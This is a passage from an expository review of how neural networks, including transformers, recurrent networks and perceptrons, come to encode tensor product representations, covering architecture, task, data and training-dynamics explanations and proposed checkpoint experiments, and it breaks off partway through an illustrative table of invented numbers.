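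Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j ⊗ k_j) q

The bracketed term is a TPR with values as fillers and keys as roles, and multiplying it by the query is unbinding. In the first worked example, the keys would be the role vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the query (1, −1) would retrieve the first letter.

*Linear transformers* replace softmax with a function that permits this rearrangement, so they can store all their past input in one matrix of fixed size. Each new token adds a value bound to a key to this matrix. An ordinary transformer instead keeps a growing list of separate keys and values. Schlag and his co-authors show that the linear transformer's memory is formally equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a design that Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s, in which one network learns to program the weights of another.

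Because the memory has a fixed size, it has the same limit that Smolensky had worked out for TPRs. With too many keys, retrieving one value also brings back parts of others. Schlag and colleagues therefore propose that, before storing a new value, the network look up what is already stored under the same key and replace some or all of it.

They also point out that the designers of classic TPRs knew the structure in advance and chose the roles to match, whereas a linear transformer learns its keys and values. Its architecture guarantees the binding operation, but a key might encode a grammatical position, the meaning of a word or something with no simple description. After the first layer, keys and values are computed from vectors that already contain context, so even a perfect TPR of keys and values need not be a TPR of words and positions. The memory is also a matrix inside one layer, while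 McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to the vectors that pass between layers.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) show by construction that a modified transformer can use such structures to do something difficult. They designed a programming language for manipulating symbols and a compiler that turns its programs into the network's weights. In one type of task, the network sees a single example of a pattern and must apply it to new material. If the example turns *the program was translated by a compiler* into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network must turn *my big dog was chased by a small black cat* into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The main version uses random strings of meaningless symbols, so that knowledge of English can't help.

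The language is Turing-universal, meaning its programs can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. The construction therefore shows that a network close to a transformer can process symbols. It gives no reason to expect that training would find these weights, and Smolensky and colleagues say they do not address how training produces the ability in real language models.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how trained language models continue abstract patterns such as ABA, and found three types of attention head. *Symbol abstraction heads* in early layers convert tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to one another. *Symbolic induction heads* in the middle layers predict the next variable. *Retrieval heads* in later layers then look up the token that belongs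 to that variable.

The variables act like roles and the tokens like fillers, so the last step resembles unbinding. But to tell ABA from ABB, a network has to detect that two tokens are the same, which makes its attention depend on content. Attention in these heads therefore performs binding without meeting the condition of the identity. The heads also result from training, so they show what attention can learn to do, not what it does by default.

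### The same argument for networks without attention

Perceptrons and gated recurrent networks also reach close TPR fits on letter lists, which rules out attention as the only cause. It might seem to rule out architecture altogether, but simplified versions of these networks produce TPRs as well:

| Simplified network | Contribution of the letter at position j | Role supplied by the architecture |
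|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, before any non-linear step | W_j x_j | the input slot |
| Recurrent network without gates or non-linear steps | Uⁿ⁻ʲ V x_j | distance from the end of the list |
| Attention layer with position-only weights | Σ_h α_hj M_h x_j | the list of attention weights |

A perceptron joins the vectors of all its input slots end to end and multiplies the joined vector by one large matrix. This multiplies each slot's vector by its own block of the matrix, W_j, and adds the results, so the output is a sum with one contribution per slot. In McCoy and colleagues' perceptron, only one non-linear step, which sets negative numbers to zero, separates this sum from the vector they analysed.

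The perceptron's architecture also favors reusing its fillers. It represents each of the 26 letters by a vector of only ten numbers, which is the same in every slot. If we know what enough letters contribute in the third slot, we can work out the block W₃ and predict what the other letters contribute there. This may be why the perceptrons passed the withheld-pair test without the penalty that some other networks needed.

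In the simplified recurrent network, each step multiplies the running vector by a matrix U and adds the new letter's vector multiplied by a matrix V. By the end of a list of n letters, the contribution of the letter at position j has been multiplied by U a total of n − j times. The letter's role is therefore its distance from the end, whatever the values in U and V.

Real recurrent networks often depart from this default. Those trained to copy digits, for example, mostly use each digit's position from the left as its role. The gates and non-linear steps make other roles possible, and training on the task determines which ones the network uses. So the architecture could explain why a recurrent network's encoding is a sum, but not, by itself, which roles the sum uses.

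All three simplified networks multiply the letters' vectors by matrices and add the results. A bottom-up explanation can be based on this shared step, but it must still account for why the non-linear parts of the real networks distort the sum so little.

### Building the binding in

If ordinary architectures only make TPRs easy to learn, a network with explicit role-filler binding, such as the TP-Transformer, might do better. Each of its attention heads generates a role vector and multiplies its output by that vector element by element, a simpler operation related to the tensor product.

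*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) compared a TP-Transformer with a standard transformer. Both were trained on a collection of 112 million mathematics problems, which they read and answered one character at a time. In earlier work on the same collection, the TP-Transformer answered 80.67% of problems correctly and the standard transformer 77.42%.

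Russin and his co-authors asked whether the networks worked out the parts of an arithmetic expression separately. In (4 + 2) / 3, for example, the vector at the plus sign should encode the partial result, 6. If so, two problems with similar sums should have similar vectors at the plus sign. They measured how strongly the distance between two vectors at an operator correlated with the difference between the two partial results:

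| | TP-Transformer | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the operator's own result | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Correlation with the results of other operators | 0.122 | 0.167 |

Both networks had learned to track partial results to about the same degree, so explicit binding made no visible difference to this aspect of their representations. Both also did much worse on problems with larger numbers or more terms than those in training.

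The TP-Transformer's lead was larger on arithmetic, where it was about 83% accurate and the standard network about 61%. But comparing these two networks isn't a fair test of binding, because the TP-Transformer had more parameters (49 million versus 44 million) and had trained for more steps (1.7 million versus 700,000).

The similar correlations are consistent with the idea that a standard transformer learns much of what is built into the TP-Transformer, but they don't establish it. Russin and colleagues measured whether vectors encode numerical values and did not fit TPRs to either network, so the standard transformer might use role-filler pairs or encode partial results in some other way.

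The TP-Transformer also has less built-in structure than its name implies. The architecture provides a binding operation, but training has to find useful roles for it. A head sums the values it attends to before multiplying the result by its role vector, so everything in the sum gets the same role. It binds a single token to the role if it attends only to that token, and a whole bag of words if it attends uniformly. If the role vector is all ones, the head works like an ordinary attention head.

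### Is the structure there before training?

The most direct way to look for bottom-up pressure is to examine untrained networks, because no task has influenced them yet. Two studies measured how similar the representations of untrained language models were to one another, but they did not test whether the models' vectors had TPR structure.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to randomly initialised versions of them. They measured the similarity between models in two ways. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs in space, disregarding rotation and overall size, and is 1 for identical arrangements. The second measure is the overlap between the inputs that each model places closest together. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both measures,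 with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 and an overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less alike.

The identity suggests why this could happen. Untrained transformers usually start with small random weights, so the dot products of queries and keys are close to zero and attention is nearly uniform. Each model would then compute something like an average of the same words. Usama and Chang propose a related mechanism for trained models. Their models had more similar vectors on problems that few of them could solve, and attention was more spread out on those problems, although this is only a correlation. Models that all compute a bag of words will have similar vectors without binding anything, so the similarity is not evidence of distinct roles.

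The size of the gap is also uncertain. In Usama and Chang's main analysis, the trained models had an average CKA of 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, about as high as in untrained models.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that the answer can depend on the measure. The study compared Qwen2, which reads text from left to right, with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions:

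| Similarity of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training made these two models far less alike when measured by CKA, but more alike when measured by nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour result is the opposite of what Usama and Chang found with a similar measure. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few very large numbers in the trained vectors, which can dominate that measure. In the same study, vectors for related words were closer together than expected by chance in the trained versions of both models, but not in the untrained ones.

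The study also offers limited evidence that architecture predicts which trained models are similar. Three left-to-right models had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another, and at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5. A small network trained to translate one model's vectors into another's picked the right match out of 20 between left-to-right models 45% to 50% of the time, but did no better than chance from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. However, the nearest-neighbour scores for the two groups overlapped, and FLAN-T5 was the only model of its kind. It also differed from the others in its training data and objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

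Even a clear result would reveal little about the origin of TPRs. Two networks can both encode role-filler pairs but arrange their inputs differently because they use different roles or weight words differently. The comparisons by Cárdenas Piepereit and by Usama and Chang are therefore evidence about how much of a representation comes from the architecture, but only weak evidence about whether its binding does.

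McCoy and colleagues report fitting TPRs to only two untrained encoders, a true TPR and a lookup table with random entries, both artificial and used to check the withheld-pair test. Neither is an ordinary network, so they can't show what a transformer or a recurrent network encodes at initialisation. But decoders learned to copy lists from both, so an encoding can be useful before any task has shaped it. For copying, then, a decoder can adapt to whatever additive code the encoder provides, systematic or not. If the encoder can also learn, the need to copy the list correctly creates no obvious pressure to replace a lookup table with reusable parts.

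## How could the task, the data or the learning rule produce them?

A network that reverses lists must output BA when it receives AB, and AB when it receives BA. Its decoder learns about the list only through the encoding, so the two lists need different encodings. The same is true of any two lists with different answers. In copying, reversing and interleaving, every list has its own answer, so the encoding must be *invertible*: the whole list must be recoverable from it. (Sorting makes no such demand, and sorting networks keep much less information about order.)

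Each step of this argument is sound, and together they explain why the encoding contains order. But many other codes are also invertible, so the argument doesn't explain why the encoding is a TPR.

### A task fixes information, not format

A list of two letters can be written as a two-digit number, with A as 1 and B as 2. Squaring that number gives a second code for the list.

| List | Two-digit code | Squared code |
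|---|---|---|
| AA | 11 | 121 |
| AB | 12 | 144 |
| BA | 21 | 441 |
| BB | 22 | 484 |
| AB + BA | 33 | 585 |
| AA + BB | 33 | 605 |

The two-digit code is a TPR whose roles are the numbers 10 and 1. The squared code isn't even additive, since the last two rows differ. But it contains the same information, and a decoder that can take square roots would do just as well with it.

A network that has to handle new lists can't use a code that assigns an arbitrary number to each list, because the encoder would have no way to find the number for a list it had never seen. But it could use the squared code, which follows a rule and so extends to new lists as easily as the two-digit code does. The task determines which inputs the encoding has to keep apart, but something else must determine how the encodings are arranged.

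Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows how loosely a single task can constrain a network's representations. The "world" is a map of 5,075 real cities, and the seven tasks are geometric questions about it, such as the distance between two cities, the angle three cities form, or whether two line segments cross. The transformers never receive the coordinates, only city codes and answers, as in "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769".

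Park trained separate transformers, each on a single task. For most tasks, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from the network's vectors, but the arrangement of those vectors varied greatly. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass directions produced scattered clusters. Changing only the random seed could also change the arrangement substantially.

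Networks trained on two tasks each developed representations that were much more alike, as measured by CKA, than those of networks trained on one task, even when the two-task networks had no task in common. Their average similarity in the later layers reached about 0.85. Park tests the explanation that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one.

This could matter for language models, since predicting text involves many tasks at once. It can't account for the list networks, because each learned only one task. Park also didn't fit TPRs, so the convergence is towards a common map that may not be a sum of filler-role pairs.

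### What could fix the format?

A decoder that reads in a simple way would restrict the encoding much more than the task does. Suppose that it recovers the letter in position j by multiplying the encoding E by a matrix U_j, and that the result is exactly that letter's vector:

U_j E = f_j

If we stack the matrices for all the positions into one matrix U, then UE is the list of letter vectors placed end to end. This list is a sum with one contribution per position, and every position uses the same set of letter vectors, so it is a TPR with systematic binding. Anything else in E has no effect on the decoder's output. A purely linear decoder would therefore force the part of the encoding it uses to be a TPR, even if the encoder were highly non-linear.

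Real decoders don't meet this condition exactly. They contain non-linear steps, and training requires only that the correct letter get the highest score, not that the decoder recover its vector perfectly. The derivation describes a pressure whose strength depends on how much non-linear computation the decoder can easily do. It does agree with the earlier findings that changing the decoder changes the encoding, and that decoders work almost perfectly on fitted TPRs that don't match the real vectors exactly.

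Limited space is a less convincing cause. The letter networks had vectors of 64 numbers, while 26 letters in six positions make 156 pairs, so the pairs can't all have independent directions. A TPR with ten numbers per letter and six per position would fit, since it needs only 60. But a network could also use 60 numbers by reserving ten for each position and arranging the 26 letters differently in each group of ten, which would involve no systematic binding. Very tight space may even make separate roles less likely, as in the small recurrent networks that stored position as magnitude.

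Reusing fillers has a clearer advantage during learning, because what a network learns about a word in one position carries over to other positions. How much this helps depends on the data. In the 2018 experiments, about 5,000 of the 50,000 lists began with any given digit, which is plenty to learn each pairing of digit and position separately. In ordinary text, most nouns rarely occur in most grammatical positions, so a network that learned every pairing of noun and position separately would make many avoidable errors.

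If networks fully exploited this advantage, though, they should cope well with pairs that never occurred in training. Often they don't.

### The word2vec thought experiment

McCoy and colleagues point out a puzzle in their own results. Networks encode structure compositionally, yet many studies have found that they generalise poorly to new combinations. In one experiment the paper cites, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If a word such as *hedgehog* had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made errors when it appeared as an object.

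Their possible answer starts from word2vec. Its vectors are known for analogies: the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, is close to *queen*. (Later work questioned how well this holds, but McCoy and colleagues assume it for the sake of argument.) Imagine that training has produced these vectors:

- *man* is (2, 1) and *woman* is (2, 4).
- *king* is (5, 1) and *queen* is (5, 4).

The analogy works, since (5, 1) − (2, 1) + (2, 4) = (5, 4). But nothing in word2vec's lookup table connects the four entries, and training moved each one to its place separately. If the training text had never contained *queen*, that word's entry would have stayed at its starting point, say (−1, 0.3), and the analogy would fail for it but still hold for other words.

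A filler-role pair might be like *queen*, in that training might make the representation of each pair it includes fit a tensor product representation (TPR), but not those of other pairs. Such a network would have compositional representations of everything it had learned, yet would still fail on *hedgehog* as an object if training had left that pair out. It would also pass the withheld-pair test, because that test hides pairs only from the fitted formula, not from the network during training.

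The comparison isn't exact, because most networks use the same input vector for *hedgehog* wherever it occurs and so share something between positions that a lookup table of pairs would not. The decoder might also be unable to use an encoding that is itself adequate. McCoy and colleagues present the thought experiment as a possibility and leave to future work whether it applies to more complex architectures.

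Park's second experiment suggests that something similar can happen in a transformer. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks, added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic under the name Atlantis, and continued training it on questions about them. When the new questions concerned angles and compass directions, the network represented the new cities in their proper places, and a probe trained only on the old cities located them fairly well. When distance was one of the tasks, the errors were nearly ten times as large. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

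These transformers read city codes character by character, so they had no separate table entry for each city. Even so, a new city did not necessarily fit the orderly pattern formed by the old ones. Whether it did depended on the task used to teach the network about it. However, the Atlantis test involves new elements, while the puzzle is about new combinations of familiar ones.

There is also evidence that an item can join a pattern without direct examples of the relation. In word2vec and in large language models, the vectors for the months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every sentence that mentioned two months and found that word embeddings of moderate size still formed the circle. Each month also occurs with many other words whose frequency depends on the time of year, and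 these co-occurrences are enough to place it on the circle. A word missing from the text has no co-occurrences to place it, and *hedgehog* as an object lies somewhere between the two cases.

Training can also improve generalisation without any change of architecture. In *meta-learning*, a network is trained on a long series of small learning problems, each ending with a test on new cases. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which meta-learning made ordinary networks much better at new combinations, whereas standard training on perfectly systematic data had not. So the ability to extend a compositional code may need its own top-down pressure, beyond whatever produces the code.

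### Linear structure from predicting the next word

Gradient descent could also favour additive codes by itself. Several theoretical studies explain why language models so often encode a concept as a direction, and their explanation doesn't depend on the architecture.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) consider a simplified world of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word is royal and whether it is female. The context determines some of the concepts, and the next word reveals all of them. As in a real language model, the probability of word y after context x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is a vector for the context and g(y) is a vector for the word. In the theory, both vectors come from lookup tables, so no architecture can impose a pattern on them.

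Now compare two words that differ only in gender. The logarithm of their relative probability is

f(x) · (g(*king*) − g(*queen*))

If the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are, then f(x) · (g(*man*) − g(*woman*)) must equal f(x) · (g(*king*) − g(*queen*)). Because this holds for all those contexts, the two differences must agree in every direction that the context vectors cover. Gender therefore has a single direction, which gives the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen".

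Jiang and colleagues' second result drops the demanding assumption of equal odds everywhere and relies on gradient descent. Some contexts rule out one gender, so one of the two words should have a probability of zero, which the formula can approach but never reach as the vectors grow without limit. Earlier mathematical work had shown that on problems of this kind gradient descent settles on the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. If the context vectors stay fixed, every pair of words that differs only in gender poses the same separation problem, so the differences between their vectors all end up parallel. In simulations, linear structure appeared even when the researchers chose the relations among concepts at random.

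The proof covers only part of the training problem, because it holds the context vectors fixed and uses a simplified measure of error. It also has limited relevance to TPRs. If "the subject is *cats*" and "the object is *cats*" are two concepts, the theory can explain why each has its own direction and why the directions add together, but not why they would share a part. The theory could therefore explain how prediction and gradient descent produce additivity, but it leaves systematic binding unexplained.

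Other theories put more weight on the statistics of the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from a table of which words follow which contexts, and treats the main axes of variation in that table as the concepts a network learns. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) instead connects a network's vectors to the probabilities of hidden concepts given the context.

Karkada and colleagues study a table that records how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. Word embeddings learn the table's strongest components, so any regularity in the table reappears in the vectors. The months form a circle because how often two of them occur together depends only on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues also cite a 2025 result on analogies by Korchinski and co-workers. If a few nearly independent attributes, such as gender and royalty,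 determine which words occur together, the table is approximately a tensor product of smaller tables, one for each attribute. Adding and subtracting vectors then completes analogies.

The data can produce product structure this way without any contribution from the architecture. But this structure combines attributes of a single word, while a tensor product representation (TPR) combines words with their positions in a sentence.

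### Data with hidden parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests how a network represents data that come from several hidden sources. Five small random processes run side by side. At each step, three of them each pick one of three symbols and the other two each pick one of four, and a fixed code turns the five symbols into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. A transformer learns to predict the next token from the sequence of token numbers alone, without being told that each token stands for five separate symbols.

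To predict well, the network has to keep track of what the tokens so far imply about the hidden state of each process. Call this information its belief. After each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ updates the belief about the whole system. The processes are *conditionally independent* if every such matrix is a tensor product of smaller ones:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾

In that case, if the belief about the whole starts as a tensor product of beliefs about the parts, it remains one. The network can update its belief about each part separately without losing information.

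Two processes with two states each show what this saves. Suppose that the first is in its state 1 with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.3. A *joint representation* stores the probabilities of the four combinations:

| | Second in state 1 | Second in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First in state 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| First in state 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The four numbers sum to 1, so a general table needs three dimensions. A *factored representation* needs only two, because it stores just 0.8 and 0.3 and recovers the table by multiplication. The difference grows quickly as processes are added. In the main experiment, each of the five processes has a three-number belief with two free dimensions, so the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

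The factored representation loses information when the processes are correlated. If both are always in the same state, with equal chances of state 1 and state 2, the table has 0.5 in two corners and zeros elsewhere. The factored representation stores 0.5 for each process, as it would for two unrelated coin flips.

The factored representation adds one contribution per process, so it has the form of a tensor product representation (TPR) with the processes as roles and the beliefs as fillers. The terms are confusing because the joint representation also uses a tensor product, but to multiply the beliefs with each other.

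The transformers learned the factored form. At initialisation, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their vectors. After training, 11 were enough, close to the 10 that the factored form predicts and far from the 135 that the joint form would need for the same share. A linear map could read the belief about each process from the vectors. Shortage of space can't explain the factored form, since networks with vectors of 480 numbers, enough for the full joint representation, gave similar results.

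Shai and colleagues also varied the symbols of one process at a time while keeping the other four fixed. The five processes used 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they occupied nearly separate, orthogonal sets of directions. The separation was already visible in the vectors for single tokens, before any attention layer. Those vectors had about 12 significant dimensions, the number needed for three processes with three symbols and two with four (3 × 2 + 2 × 3).

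The result also held when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, as long as the update matrices still factored. Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated and the factored form loses useful information. The networks still stayed close to the factored form when a fifth of the tokens were replaced, but with more noise their representations first shrank to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps, and only later expanded to capture the correlations.

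Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that they tend to prefer factored solutions more than the data require. The evidence for this preference is good, but its cause is less clear. Attention isn't essential, because simple recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gated memory) also came closer to the factored form than to the joint one, though less cleanly as their vectors grew.

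The output layer of these networks may be part of the reason. For independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The output layer computes such logarithms, up to a constant, as a linear function of the final vector, so a vector that adds up one contribution per process suits it exactly. This would be another case of a simple readout shaping the representation it reads, although Shai and colleagues did not vary the output layer to test this.

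The study's results are about additivity and orthogonal roles. It didn't test whether a network reuses parts of one process's code for another, so it doesn't show where systematic binding comes from.

### Is it because people use symbols?

Griffiths and colleagues point out that neural networks show symbol-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. In their view, these systems describe the problem a network has to solve, regardless of how the network solves it. So a network might have TPR structure because its training text has that structure.

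This is weaker evidence about the cause than it sounds, because nearly all the networks that researchers test for symbolic abilities learned from symbolic data, so there is little to compare them with. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether extensive experience with symbolic systems is necessary. They are also discussing what networks can do, and a network could behave systematically without using TPRs.

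The list experiments have the same problem. Even random lists consist of discrete letters in discrete positions, and rules such as "reverse the list" refer to both, so the input is already divided into fillers. The hidden processes of Shai and colleagues are a slightly better test, because the network's estimates of their states vary continuously and the tokens don't reveal the parts. The result there depended on the source of the data having nearly independent parts, which could also be true of data that no symbol user produced.

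*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of data, architecture and learning rule. It examines the vectors that language models have for the numbers 0 to 999. In every system it covers, including transformers, models without attention such as Mamba, and older word embeddings, the vectors contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns appear as spikes in a Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each interval.

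The same spikes appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People use round numbers more often, and a network can pick up this pattern without learning anything useful about numbers. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear probe could predict a number's last digit from its vector.

A code can have a spike at 10 whether or not numbers with the same last digit cluster together. In a simple example, each number's code is its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. If B is 0.01, then 13, 23 and 14 become 3.01, 3.02 and 4.01, and numbers with the same last digit cluster together. If B is 100, they become 103, 203 and 104, and the clusters disappear. The spike is equally large in both cases because the codes of numbers ending in 4 are still, on average, exactly 1 higher than those of numbers ending in 3.

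Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, using two versions of gradient descent, Muon and AdamW. The scores below are for the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet (linear recurrent network) | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 (linear recurrent network) | 76.7 | 80.1 |
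| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3. The LSTM had larger spikes than the transformer but no usable code until Fu and colleagues added *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. The architecture therefore made a large difference, but attention was unnecessary. The learning rule also mattered, and its effect depended on the architecture.

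They then kept the transformer and Muon and changed the text:

| Change to the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | near 0 |

All these versions produced the same spikes. The usable code depended on the words and other numbers near each number, and it weakened gradually as Fu and colleagues removed this information.

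A final experiment trained transformers on addition alone. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so to add nine-digit numbers the network must add each pair of groups and keep the last three digits of the sum. Networks trained on this task all developed the usable code, with either optimiser. Numbers of at most three digits were single tokens, so adding them did not involve this sub-problem, and the codes varied with the optimiser and the random seed. With nine-digit numbers, the task did determine the format, because the division into tokens forced every network to solve the same sub-problem.

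Number codes aren't TPRs, and the study doesn't show which cause produces filler-role structure. But it is a reason to be cautious about structure that many models share, because the statistics of the text can create a shared pattern that has no function. This objection is weaker against TPR fits when the network's own decoder uses the fitted vectors, as in the list networks and GPT-OSS, than when a newly trained decoder reads the vector of a full stop.

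### Do all networks converge anyway?

If data determine representations, networks that learn from the same world should become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different architectures and across images and text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The same paper introduced the idea Park tested, that each added task leaves fewer suitable representations.

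Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Measures such as CKA give higher scores to networks whose vectors have more dimensions, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often report only the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs to compare, and deeper networks have more, which makes a high best score more likely by chance.

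Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then counting only the similarity above that level. The trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

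Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a real trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would examine what networks use their representations for. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the shared statistics of language as well as the architecture, and find it mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer.

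Even if networks do converge, they need not converge on TPRs. In the two-digit code for lists, AA and AB are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are BA and BB. The squared code has the same neighbours but isn't additive. Conversely, writing the second letter first, so that AB becomes 21 and BA becomes 12, also gives a TPR, but the nearest neighbour of AB is now BB.

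## What would each explanation predict during training, and how could experiments separate them?

Two networks can finish training with the same tensor product structure but have acquired it in different ways. Checkpoints saved during training might reveal the difference, because they show when each part of the structure appeared. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a trained network is a snapshot of a changing process, and that a science of AI has to explain why a behaviour developed as well as how the finished network produces it. McCoy and colleagues did not follow their networks through training, so most of the experiments that could separate the effects of architecture from those of task are still proposals.

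### Five things to measure at every checkpoint

A useful training trajectory needs at least five measurements:

1. *Task accuracy* is the share of new inputs for which the network's whole output is correct.
2. *Additivity* is how closely a sum of separate contributions, one for each filler-role pair, matches the network's encodings.
3. The *best-fitting role scheme* shows which positions the network distinguishes.
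4. *Accuracy on withheld pairs* shows whether the contributions consist of reusable parts.
5. The *success of interventions* is how often editing one pair in an encoding changes the output as intended.

The usual versions of the second, fourth and fifth measurements depend on the network's own decoder, which is useless early in training. Approximation accuracy would be zero at initialisation even if the encoder computed a perfect TPR, because the untrained decoder couldn't turn any vector into the right answer. Early checkpoints therefore need versions that work without a well-trained decoder.

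For additivity, one can use the share of the variance in the encodings of new lists that the fitted TPR accounts for. One can also test equations like those for the sentence encoders, with no fitting at all. If a network uses left-to-right roles, McCoy and colleagues point out, its encodings must satisfy

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

The contributions of Q and S cancel, which leaves V, M and Z in the right places. The equation fails with bidirectional roles, because "first of two" and "first of three" are different roles. A set of such equations can therefore test for additivity and indicate which roles the network uses.

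For withheld pairs, the early version measures what share of the variance in the missing contributions the fit predicts. A random lookup table would score about zero. Withholding some pairs from the network's own training also helps, since a network might be systematic only for the pairs it was trained on.

Edits are the hardest to score because an untrained decoder may give the same output for every list, which makes every edit appear to succeed. A fairer score uses only pairs of lists for which the network gives different outputs. It counts an edit as successful if the edited encoding of the first list produces the same output as the real encoding of the second, even if that output is wrong.

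### What the explanations predict

If the structure comes from the architecture, it should be there before the network can do anything useful. If it comes from how the representation is used, it should develop as the network gets better at the task. Both could also contribute, with the architecture supplying the sum and the task later supplying distinct roles.

| Measurement | Bottom-up pressure | Top-down pressure | Mixed |
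|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | rises after the structure is in place | rises together with the structure | rises with the roles, after additivity |
| Additivity | high at or near initialisation | low at first | high at or near initialisation |
| Best-fitting roles | present early and alike for all tasks | appear with competence and differ by task | one shared role or weak roles at first, task-specific ones later |
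| Withheld pairs | predictable from the start, even if absent from training | predictable only for pairs that training has shaped | predictable once the roles are distinct |
| Edits | work as soon as the decoder can read the encoding | become reliable as accuracy rises | replacing a letter works before moving one does |

We would expect the mixed column from a transformer whose attention starts out nearly uniform, because such attention produces a sum with almost no information about order.

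A preference built into gradient descent fits none of these columns, because it would produce structure that is absent at initialisation but looks much the same whatever the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule, and counts the random initial parameters as part of the learning rule. By that division, structure at initialisation is evidence about the architecture and the scale of its starting weights together. The input may also contribute to that structure, since it already arrives as separate letters in separate positions.

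Two networks can follow different trajectories during training and reach the same end point. This table illustrates how, using invented numbers for two networks that learn to reverse lists, with four checkpoints saved for each.

| Invented measurements | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 2,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | | | | |
| Task accuracy | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Additivity (variance explained) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
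| Best-fitting roles | right-to-left | right-to-left | right-to-left | right-to-left |
| Withheld pairs (variance explained) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Successful edits | not testable | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| **Network 2** | | | | |
| Task accuracy | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Additivity (variance explained) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Best-fitting roles | none | none | right-to-left | right-to-left |
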